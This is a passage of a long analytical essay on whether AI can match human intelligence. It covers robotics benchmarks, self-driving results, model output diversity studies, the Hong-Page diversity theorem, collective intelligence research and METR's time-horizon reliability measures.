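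The same model could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. The task has several stages and takes up to five minutes. The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer", much as a parent teaches a teenager to cook. The researchers then used these instructions to train a second network to give them, and the robot did about as well without the person. This required no new recordings of movements. But Ai and colleagues cannot be certain which tasks were truly new to the model, because its very large training set may contain related skills.

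Figure, another American robotics company, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco that it had kept out of the training data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports a 56% success rate for whole tasks, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first learned from recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, and no independent reviewer has checked them.

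Other results range from nearly perfect to very poor. Sunday, a company that makes household robots, claims 99.1% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar places, and Generalist AI's *GEN-1* announcement claims over 99% on several simple tasks. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports far lower success rates for two models controlling the same robot arm, although both had trained on demonstrations from that arm. One general-purpose model almost never finished the simulated tabletop tasks in *X2Real* (2026).

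| Task | Setting | Success | Training for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry (Sunday) | Unfamiliar places | 99.1% | None in those places |
| Several simple tasks (Generalist AI) | Company tests | Over 99% | About one hour of robot data per task |
| Folding a shirt (Ai and colleagues) | Unfamiliar robot | 80% | No laundry data from that robot, but much from others |
| Three household chores (Gulf News) | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | None in those homes |
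| Nine grasping tasks (*PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report*) | Real robot arm | 47% and 63% | Demonstrations on the same arm |
| Two longer tasks (*PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report*) | Real robot arm | 31% and 45% | Demonstrations on the same arm |
| Tabletop tasks (*X2Real*) | Simulation | 4.85% | Demonstrations of the tasks |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but the highest success rates come from short or repetitive tasks. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, success also fell as tasks got longer. The model that finished 4.85% of the tabletop tasks still scored 34.21 for partial progress, because it often did the early steps correctly and failed near the end. Scores are also rising. On *RoboCasa365* (2026), a collection of everyday tasks in simulated kitchens, Xiaomi reports 57.6%, up from a previous best of 46.6%.

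Ai and colleagues also compared their model with people. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience steering robots by remote control, tried to fold shirts with a pair of robot arms they had never used for that purpose. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, almost exactly the model's rate. This is a much lower standard than folding a shirt by hand, which most adults can do much faster and nearly every time, but the model did control those arms about as well as a skilled person could on a first try.

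None of these trials involved a pizza, but after the burger and the sweet potato, it is hard to argue that baking one is beyond any foreseeable machine. Doing it reliably in a stranger's kitchen, without coaching, is harder, and there is still little evidence that machines can do that.

### Driving

At the 2023 briefing, Hoos proposed driving as a test of AGI. According to Science Media Center Germany's transcript, he said that an AGI, by any sensible definition, could drive a car, since any 17-year-old can in principle. He thought machines were nowhere near being able to do this and noted that the trials in San Francisco were starting to look less promising.

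That judgment now looks wrong. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described self-driving cars as widely deployed, though still restricted to certain areas and sometimes under human supervision. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel. They had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in this result, and the comparison covers only places where it chose to operate.

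Kersting's version of the test was harder because he wanted a machine that could drive after brief training. A teenager learns in dozens of hours, whereas Waymo spent years on test drives and simulations. Waymo's software also does nothing except drive. It has therefore largely passed Hoos's test without being anything like an AGI, just as Deep Blue won at chess without general intelligence. Its success shows that a machine can drive, but contributes little to the goal of building one system with all of a person's abilities.

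### Social norms

Kersting thought social norms were harder than mathematics. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and his colleagues asked language models to rate how appropriate people would find various behaviours in 555 everyday situations. They measured how close each model and each human participant came to the average human rating. GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant, and three other models, including GPT-5, came closer than at least 96% of them. These were general chatbots that the researchers had not trained for the task.

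The models still made systematic errors, which they tended to share. Predicting a rating is also easier than behaving well in a conversation that keeps changing. But the result is strong evidence that language models have learned a good deal about what people consider acceptable.

Kersting would probably reply that he meant something else. He asked who decides what a perfect world is, and an average rating does not settle that. Jessica Heesen, an ethicist on the same panel, similarly said that people have to negotiate their values first and that values differ between cultures. But if the difficulty is that people have not agreed on an answer, it does not show that they have an ability machines lack.

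### Computer use

A broad system would also have to be able to use a computer, though Kersting did not mention office work in 2023. Progress has been fast. In OSWorld, a test from 2024, the system has to complete tasks in ordinary programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that is a different test, so Astra's score can't be compared directly with the students'.

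Astra's much lower score on AutomationBench suggests that its skill with computers varies widely between kinds of task. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that OpenAI emphasised this skill when it launched the model. The higher score is therefore evidence of what a company can achieve when it targets an ability, more than of how well a general system handles work its developers did not have in mind.

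### Why breadth makes AGI harder

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and each would need a chance of about 99% to make the whole set 90% likely. If they all arrive together or not at all, the chance of having all ten is 90%. So someone who correctly judges each ability likely may still be far too confident about AGI.

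The truth could easily lie between these figures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something, such as a collapse in funding, prevents all ten abilities. If they are otherwise independent, and each still has a 90% chance overall, the chance of getting all ten is about 55%. Or suppose the abilities fall into three independent groups, and those in each group arrive together. The chance is then 0.9³, or 73%.

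Multiplying probabilities in this way can also exaggerate the difficulty. If we split each ability into two and give every part a 90% chance, the probability of achieving them all, assuming independence, falls from 35% to 12%, although the machines have not changed. The parts of one ability usually depend on each other, so listing them separately does not always make the goal harder.

There is good evidence that many abilities rise together. Seven of the ten scores in Hendrycks's test went up between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The effect extends to robots. The robot model π0.7 began as a model trained on text and images. It got better at folding clothes on an unfamiliar robot when a second model, which had learned from pictures and videos on the web, generated images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

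But other results suggest that models cannot learn everything from text and pictures. When Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5 without web data and tested it on familiar kinds of objects, its success rate fell only from 83% to 82%. When the company instead removed the data from stationary robots in other homes, the model's instruction-following rate fell from 86% to 66%. Skill with objects seems to depend heavily on data from robots, which companies have to collect separately. Three of Hendrycks's scores, including the one for storing new memories, did not improve between the two GPT models.

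The view that abilities fall into a few groups therefore fits better than either extreme. Abilities that a model can learn from text and images have mostly improved together, while long-term memory and skilled movement have lagged. As a result, some abilities are far above the human standard and others far below it. Performance can also be uneven within a single skill. At the robot games where Tiangong Ultra beat Usain Bolt's time, rivals crashed into the same mat and stayed on the floor with twisted limbs, as taz describes.

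With such a profile, the slowest ability matters more than the correlations. The chance of having all ten abilities can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If nine are certain and the tenth has a 30% chance, the chance of having all ten is 30%, however the abilities are correlated. Breadth is therefore a reason to expect AGI later than most of the abilities it requires, but how much later depends on what is holding back the last one. For robots, the jump from 9% to 56% in Figure's test suggests that the right data can shorten the delay considerably.

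### Leaving out the body

Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work, so they exclude physical skills such as making a pizza or playing the cello. Using such a definition changes the question but doesn't answer Kersting, whose examples were mostly physical. The narrower question may well be better for some purposes, such as an employer deciding whether to automate an accounts department.

The line between mind and body is hard to draw, though. Hoos defined AGI by the intellectual range of humans, but also insisted that an AGI must be able to drive, which requires seeing and reacting but very little dexterity. The shirt-folding experiment suggests a way to draw the line. If a person controlling a robot's arms remotely can do a task that the machine can't do with the same arms, the arms are good enough and the machine is failing at perception, planning or control. If the person fails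 too, the arms may be at fault. There is good reason for a definition limited to cognitive work to ignore failures caused by poor hands, but less reason for it to ignore failures of perception, planning or control.

### One system made of several

Another reply is that one system can call on others. According to Berliner Zeitung, researchers at Stanford and Caltech did this in HomeBody. Astra directs a humanoid robot by choosing from five skills, such as opening a drawer or grasping. Astra determines what should happen and where, and a laptop calculates how the arm should move. If the hand misses, the robot tries another grip or changes position. If that fails, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan.

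In a laboratory kitchen that was new to the system, the robot threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons, and found someone's pills in a drawer and fetched them. The researchers have shown only these two tasks in one kitchen, and some of the video runs at 14 times real speed. The robot stands still while it waits for Astra, and its finger motors overheat. In a separate test by the non-profit RoboCurve, Astra used two robot arms to put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at a trickier task.

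This reply partly answers Kersting. He wanted a single system, but he imagined it with separate centres, one regulating another, and HomeBody is built roughly like that. Someone who asks for their pills and gets them has no reason to care how many programs were involved. But a coordinator can only use skills the system already has. A person who has never baked a pizza can learn to, while someone would have to add any skill HomeBody lacks. To match a person's breadth, such a system would also have to learn new skills by itself, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

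### Whether one system is worth building

Hoos said that packing every ability into one system had no clear advantage. He credited Kersting with the point, which is a little odd because Kersting had just demanded a single system. Perhaps both men were describing what the term AGI implies without wanting to build such a system. Hoos's example was software for logical reasoning, which engineers use to check that computer chips work correctly. He said it had improved enormously over 20 years without anyone combining it sensibly with large language models.

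Today's commercial robots support his view, because they are useful without abilities unrelated to their work, such as discussing philosophy. According to Rivière and Denain, machines that pick items in warehouses are over 99% reliable, and they work in spaces that companies have designed around them. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate.

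Other evidence has weakened his objection since 2023. A broad system can have an advantage because what it learns from one task helps with another. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute in which a broadly trained model, after further training on each task, did at least as well as single-task models on nearly all of them. π0.7 matched models that Physical Intelligence had tuned separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it was faster at building boxes and at some of the laundry. Homes also change too much for a specialist to be practical, since few people would want to retrain their robot every time they bought a new pan.

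Even where Hoos is right, his argument addresses whether anyone should want a single system to have all human abilities, rather than whether one can. It might still affect the forecast, because if specialised tools are good enough for most customers, companies have less reason to pay for developing the last few abilities, and AGI could arrive later.

### Effects before the last gap closes

Hoos also said at the briefing that the danger from AGI begins well before anyone achieves it. He thought part of that danger already existed in 2023, because people credited AI systems with abilities they did not have. taz makes a related point in its essay on the human standard, that AI is not harmless while it is less clever than people and does not suddenly become dangerous when it overtakes them.

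Even if this reply is right, AGI could still be far off, as Kersting forecasts. But like the paperclip example, the reply is a reason not to be reassured by that forecast. A system that could do most office work, write software and run laboratory equipment would change the economy and could cause great harm, even if it lacked some human abilities, such as playing the cello.

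## Variety: how people and groups differ from one another

A million people would cook many different dinners, because they grew up in different places, learned from different teachers and like different food. A robot that could cook, drive and fill in forms would have much of one person's breadth, but a million copies of it might all cook the same dinner. If Kersting's "diversity" means this variety, whether a machine needs it to match human intelligence depends on what variety contributes to that intelligence.

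### Learning from other people

Other people worked out most of what an adult knows how to do, such as baking bread, doing long division and using a calendar. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging quantities, locations and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws a similar lesson from European explorers who starved where local people ate well. The explorers were no less clever than the locals, but nobody had taught them how to find and prepare the food.

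Knowledge of this kind accumulates because people change some of what they copy. A baker alters an inherited recipe, the neighbours adopt the version they prefer, and their children start from that one. If every baker made the same loaf, nobody would have anything better to copy. But building on others' work is not always the best method. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared chains of people who each improved the last person's solution with groups whose members worked separately and kept the best result. The better method depended on how complex the problem was and how much freedom each person had to change the solution.

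A February 2026 essay in The Conversation argued that comparing AI with individual people is a "category error" because human thought is collective. It pointed out that about 80% of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000, which is a good reason to expect machines to lack variety. But the history of human knowledge doesn't by itself make variety a requirement for AGI. A student can learn calculus without repeating the rivalry between Newton and Leibniz, and a language model can likewise learn from written results it had no part in producing. Variety matters more for adding to human knowledge than for using it.

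### Collective intelligence

Groups can also do things that none of their members can do alone. At least one human tester solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the average tester failed many. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are better than others at tasks in general, as some people are.

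Researchers put 120 people into groups of three for up to five hours. Each group solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor, which they named *c* by analogy with *g*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated with that result at only 0.18, and the intelligence of its most intelligent member at 0.13, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

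A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. Its final task was an architectural design problem. When 63 people worked on it alone, their intelligence scores predicted how well they did, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not predict how well the group did. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also had a higher *c*, largely because the women were better at reading emotions from the photographs.

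Later researchers disagreed about whether *c* exists. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2016), Bates and Gupta argued that group intelligence comes from the members' own intelligence, which accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups in their studies. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, found support for *c* in data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups.

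In the same year, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, noticed that Woolley and her co-authors had succeeded every time they tried to reproduce the factor, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Across eight samples, *c* correlated with performance on other tasks at 0.26, half its correlation with performance at checkers in the original study. The members' average intelligence correlated at 0.06, but in only five samples, and earlier reviews of group performance had put the correlation at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

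In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) analysed the scores of 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. They also point out that Riedl's analysis covered only studies that used its authors' own set of tests. Their two-factor result is also tentative because it comes from so few groups.

Even if *c* is real, it is weak evidence for the value of variety. These experiments measured how well groups worked, but didn't test whether members who thought differently did better together. A group of three similar people who listen to one another could have a high *c*. Studies that do measure diversity have found both benefits and harm, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*.

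### The Hong and Page theorem

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page use a mathematical argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) to claim that a team chosen at random from a diverse population can beat a team of its best individual performers. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that by diversity they meant different ways of representing and solving a problem, which need not follow differences of race, gender or age.

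A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem has four possible answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10. Solver A can get from 1 or 2 to 10, but gets stuck at 3. Solver B can get from 3 to 10, but gets stuck at 1 and 2. If each answer is equally likely as a starting point, A averages (10 + 10 + 3 + 10) / 4, or 8.25, and B averages 5.75. A second copy of A gets stuck where the first does, so two copies still average 8.25, while A and B together always reach 10.

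The theorem generalises this example under several conditions:

- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and running the same solver twice adds nothing.
- Every solver gets stuck somewhere short of the best answer.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The theorem concerns a very large pool of solvers drawn at random from a fixed set of types, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, there is some group size at which a random group will do better than an equally large group of the best solvers in the pool.

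The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that these conditions practically assume the conclusion. She illustrates the proof with six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six types; the chance of missing one is below 0.1%. By the third condition, this random group always finds the best answer. Ten thousand rolls will include the best type more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are copies of one solver and all get stuck in the same place. Thompson concludes that the theorem is of no use to an employer, who cannot hire fifty clones of one applicant. She also found that the theorem as originally stated was false without the further condition that no two answers have the same value.

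Hong and Page had supported the theorem with a simulation. They assigned random values to 2,000 points on a circle, and each solver searched for the highest value by jumping ahead in steps of three set lengths. A team of ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but doubted that diversity explained it. She scored each team's diversity by how much its solvers' step lengths differed. In her example, the random team scored 131 and the team of the best solvers scored 120, but teams with the maximum score of 135 did worse than the median random team. She attributes Hong and Page's result to randomness, which often improves search methods.

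*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem and calls her mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though it values her point about randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reruns the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. The type of task probably matters. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability matters more in hard technical problems. Errors in estimates can cancel out, but a group of people who can't prove a theorem may do no better than one of them alone.

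The theorem may apply better to machines than to job applicants. Thompson observes that ten copies of one algorithm assigned to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the work. A company that runs ten thousand copies of one language model does have clones, but they don't behave identically, because the model chooses its words partly at random and users give it different instructions. Researchers can measure how much the copies differ.

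### How to count ideas

Counting distinct ideas is a poor measure of variety because it gives a rare idea the same weight as a common one. A better measure uses entropy. If a share *p* of the answers contains each idea, the effective variety is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the sum runs over all the ideas. The result is the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied.

Suppose people give 40 ideas, each equally often. The entropy is ln 40, so the effective variety is 40. Suppose a model gives only three ideas, in 70%, 20% and 10% of its answers. The entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802, so the effective variety is e^0.802, or about 2.2. The variety is this low even if a judge would rate every one of the model's answers above the average human one, so a test that marks answers one at a time cannot detect the loss.

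### The sameness of model answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured variety differently. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as one for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models and reported on 25 of the models in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. A program then turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that two answers with nearly the same meaning get a similarity close to 1.

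When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

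Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how much these numbers prove. The first study compared its results with pairs of answers to different requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang's data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under settings meant to increase variety, so some sameness remains after the stricter comparison, but less than the original figures suggest.

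The critics also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including several from 2026. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective variety was 6.2, but some models had listed several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. By the similarity measure, the newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones.

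One probable cause is training on human ratings, which teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that raters liked. In 2024 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that this step makes a model's output less diverse than training on example answers alone. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that automated graders agreed less with people when the answers were about equally good. This might help explain the loss of diversity, because if a grader arbitrarily scores one of two good answers higher, a model trained on its scores will learn to stop giving the other.

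### People as the comparison

The two studies cannot show whether models are less varied than people, because neither has a usable human baseline. Human writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so people might choose that metaphor as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

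In 2025 Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to models from many companies. The models' answers resembled one another more than people's answers did. In a much larger study, published in 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin, Karim Jerbi and colleagues compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person, though the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. GPT-4's lists also varied far less from one another than people's did. It put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while the most common human word, "car", appeared in under 2% of people's.

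People who take ideas from a model may become more alike too. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers could see story ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Opinions are a harder test because a model has to reproduce disagreement. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer a political survey as various Americans, described by traits such as age, race and party. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied too little. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave models far more detail, using hundreds of answers from each real person. Across 19 studies, the answers of these "digital twins" correlated with the person's own at only about 0.2 on average, and they also varied less than people's answers.

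Joon Sung Park and colleagues had better results in 2024, when they gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. It predicted each person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later. For someone who repeated 80% of their answers, the model would typically get about 68% right. So a single model can produce a wide range of views, but the researchers had to supply the variety by interviewing a thousand people.

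Without such material, a model's answers tend to resemble those of particular cultures. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with a survey of values in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less ChatGPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT models expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the newer models to answer as someone from a given country, the match improved for 71 to 81% of countries. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the bias may now be larger or smaller.

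### Ways to add variety

The simplest remedy is to use several models. If 18 models each had three favourite ideas, in the proportions 70, 20 and 10%, and no two models shared an idea, their combined effective variety would be 18 × 2.2, or about 40. If they all had the same three favourites, it would still be 2.2. When Jiang and colleagues tested 25 models, the 50 most similar answers to each request came from eight models on average. That figure would be one if the models were fully distinct and, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate, about 22 if they were fully interchangeable. The real models therefore differ, but together they provide much less variety than 25 fully distinct models would.

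Combining different models can also improve quality, though variety may not be the reason. In 2024 Junlin Wang and colleagues had one model merge the answers of six others. It scored 61.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 56.7% when it merged six answers from a single model. But in 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues showed that repeated answers from the best available model beat a mixture of different models by 6.6 points on the same test. The mixture did worse because it included weaker answers, which outweighed any benefit from diversity.

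Another remedy changes how a model picks its words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method meant to allow unusual words without producing nonsense. It reduced near-identical answers, but 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is no reason to give up on such methods. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues got a better result in 2025 by asking a model for several answers at once and a probability for each. This made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure.

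Assigning a model a role takes almost no effort. When Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective number of independent directions in which the answers' meanings varied rose from 17 to 29 within a single model, and from 44 to 120 for all the models together. The effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but many more answers were too unusual for the grader to classify. The researchers also did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

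A more ambitious reply is to build a society of agents that talk to one another and pass on what they learn. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents in a group and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, yet the whole group settled on one name without being told to. This counts against the claim in The Conversation that AI systems do not negotiate meaning, at least in a simple sense. But the agents became more alike as they talked, and groups developed preferences for certain names even when agents tested alone had none.

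Human groups face the same problem, and how they organise communication affects it. Gomez and Lazer's *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (2019) uses simulations to show that groups do better when they mix people with different abilities but keep people with similar knowledge together. If everyone shares everything at once, the group soon loses the differences it could have learned from. Designers could keep groups of agents apart in the same way, but this would preserve only the differences the agents started with.

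### Whether AGI needs human variety

No single person meets a standard that demands humanity's variety, and the same is true of any standard set by humanity as a whole. Someone who had to write fifty metaphors about time would soon run out of ideas, and no one holds the political opinions of a whole country. Hendrycks and colleagues use the standard of one educated adult, under which a model that always gave the same excellent metaphor would not be penalized for its lack of variety.

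The stricter standard makes sense when a machine takes the place of many people at once. Take the 40 equally common ideas again, and suppose that some people use the model's answers, which draw on only three of them. If one person in forty uses the model, the effective variety is still 39.8. If half do, it falls to about 17, and if everyone does, to 2.2. The loss is therefore visible only across the population. It would matter most in work that depends on people trying different things, such as research, where a thousand copies of one model might all miss the same solution.

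In most other work, variety has little value. People don't want many different answers to a tax question, and a bank wants its clerks to apply the same rules. Companies have good reason to train models for consistency, so the sameness of today's models partly reflects what customers want and is weak evidence that variety is hard to build. The large effects of a one-line instruction suggest that models can produce more variety than they normally do, but the small gain in distinct ideas suggests a limit that rewording the prompt may not remove.

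Kersting's position combines two standards that are hard to reconcile. In 2023 he demanded a single system, which suggests a comparison with one person. If in 2025 he meant the diversity of humanity, the fair comparison is with all machines together, including models from different countries, specialised programs and future models. Those machines are still more alike than people are, but their builders can make them more varied without putting all that variety into one system.

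## Quality: reliability, depth and learning from little data

Kersting praised the quality of human intelligence as well as its diversity. Researchers can separately measure the three parts of that quality (reliability, depth and learning from little experience), and machines have progressed very unevenly on them.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests how reliability changes as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can run by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people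 on tasks they complete.

In a March review of the method, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is well below h when β is small.

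METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

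A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But a model that never solves a third of the tasks can solve at most 67% of them, however often it tries.

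### The human times behind the longest tasks

By 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

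There is little human data for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. In its March review, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task estimated at 16 hours could take four. Estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high in general, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. One rough correction lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

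Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their length.

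Better performance can lower the headline figure, the 50% horizon. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons with every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper without those failures. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 80% horizon is the more sensible guide to reliability.

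The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

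These numbers also depend on the reference group. METR's testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task. An employee who already knew the project could be far quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace two hours of that employee's work.

### Errors over many steps

AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This could happen because small chances of error compound. If a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and one error ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

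| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do a job ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% can therefore make an impractical system useful for long jobs, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

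People are not very reliable by this standard either. METR cites research suggesting that they fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At those rates, a person would complete 100 trivial steps without an error only 37 to 61% of the time. Yet people finish much longer jobs because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. If a system errs in 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

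The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A model that misunderstands the request may check every later step against the same misunderstanding. Each step could then be correct and the result still useless. Having a second copy of the model review the work may not help, since the copy is likely to misread the request in the same way.

### Reliability in real work

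METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can usually score the result. Agents look less reliable in evidence from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

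In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so it partly reflects his own judgment.

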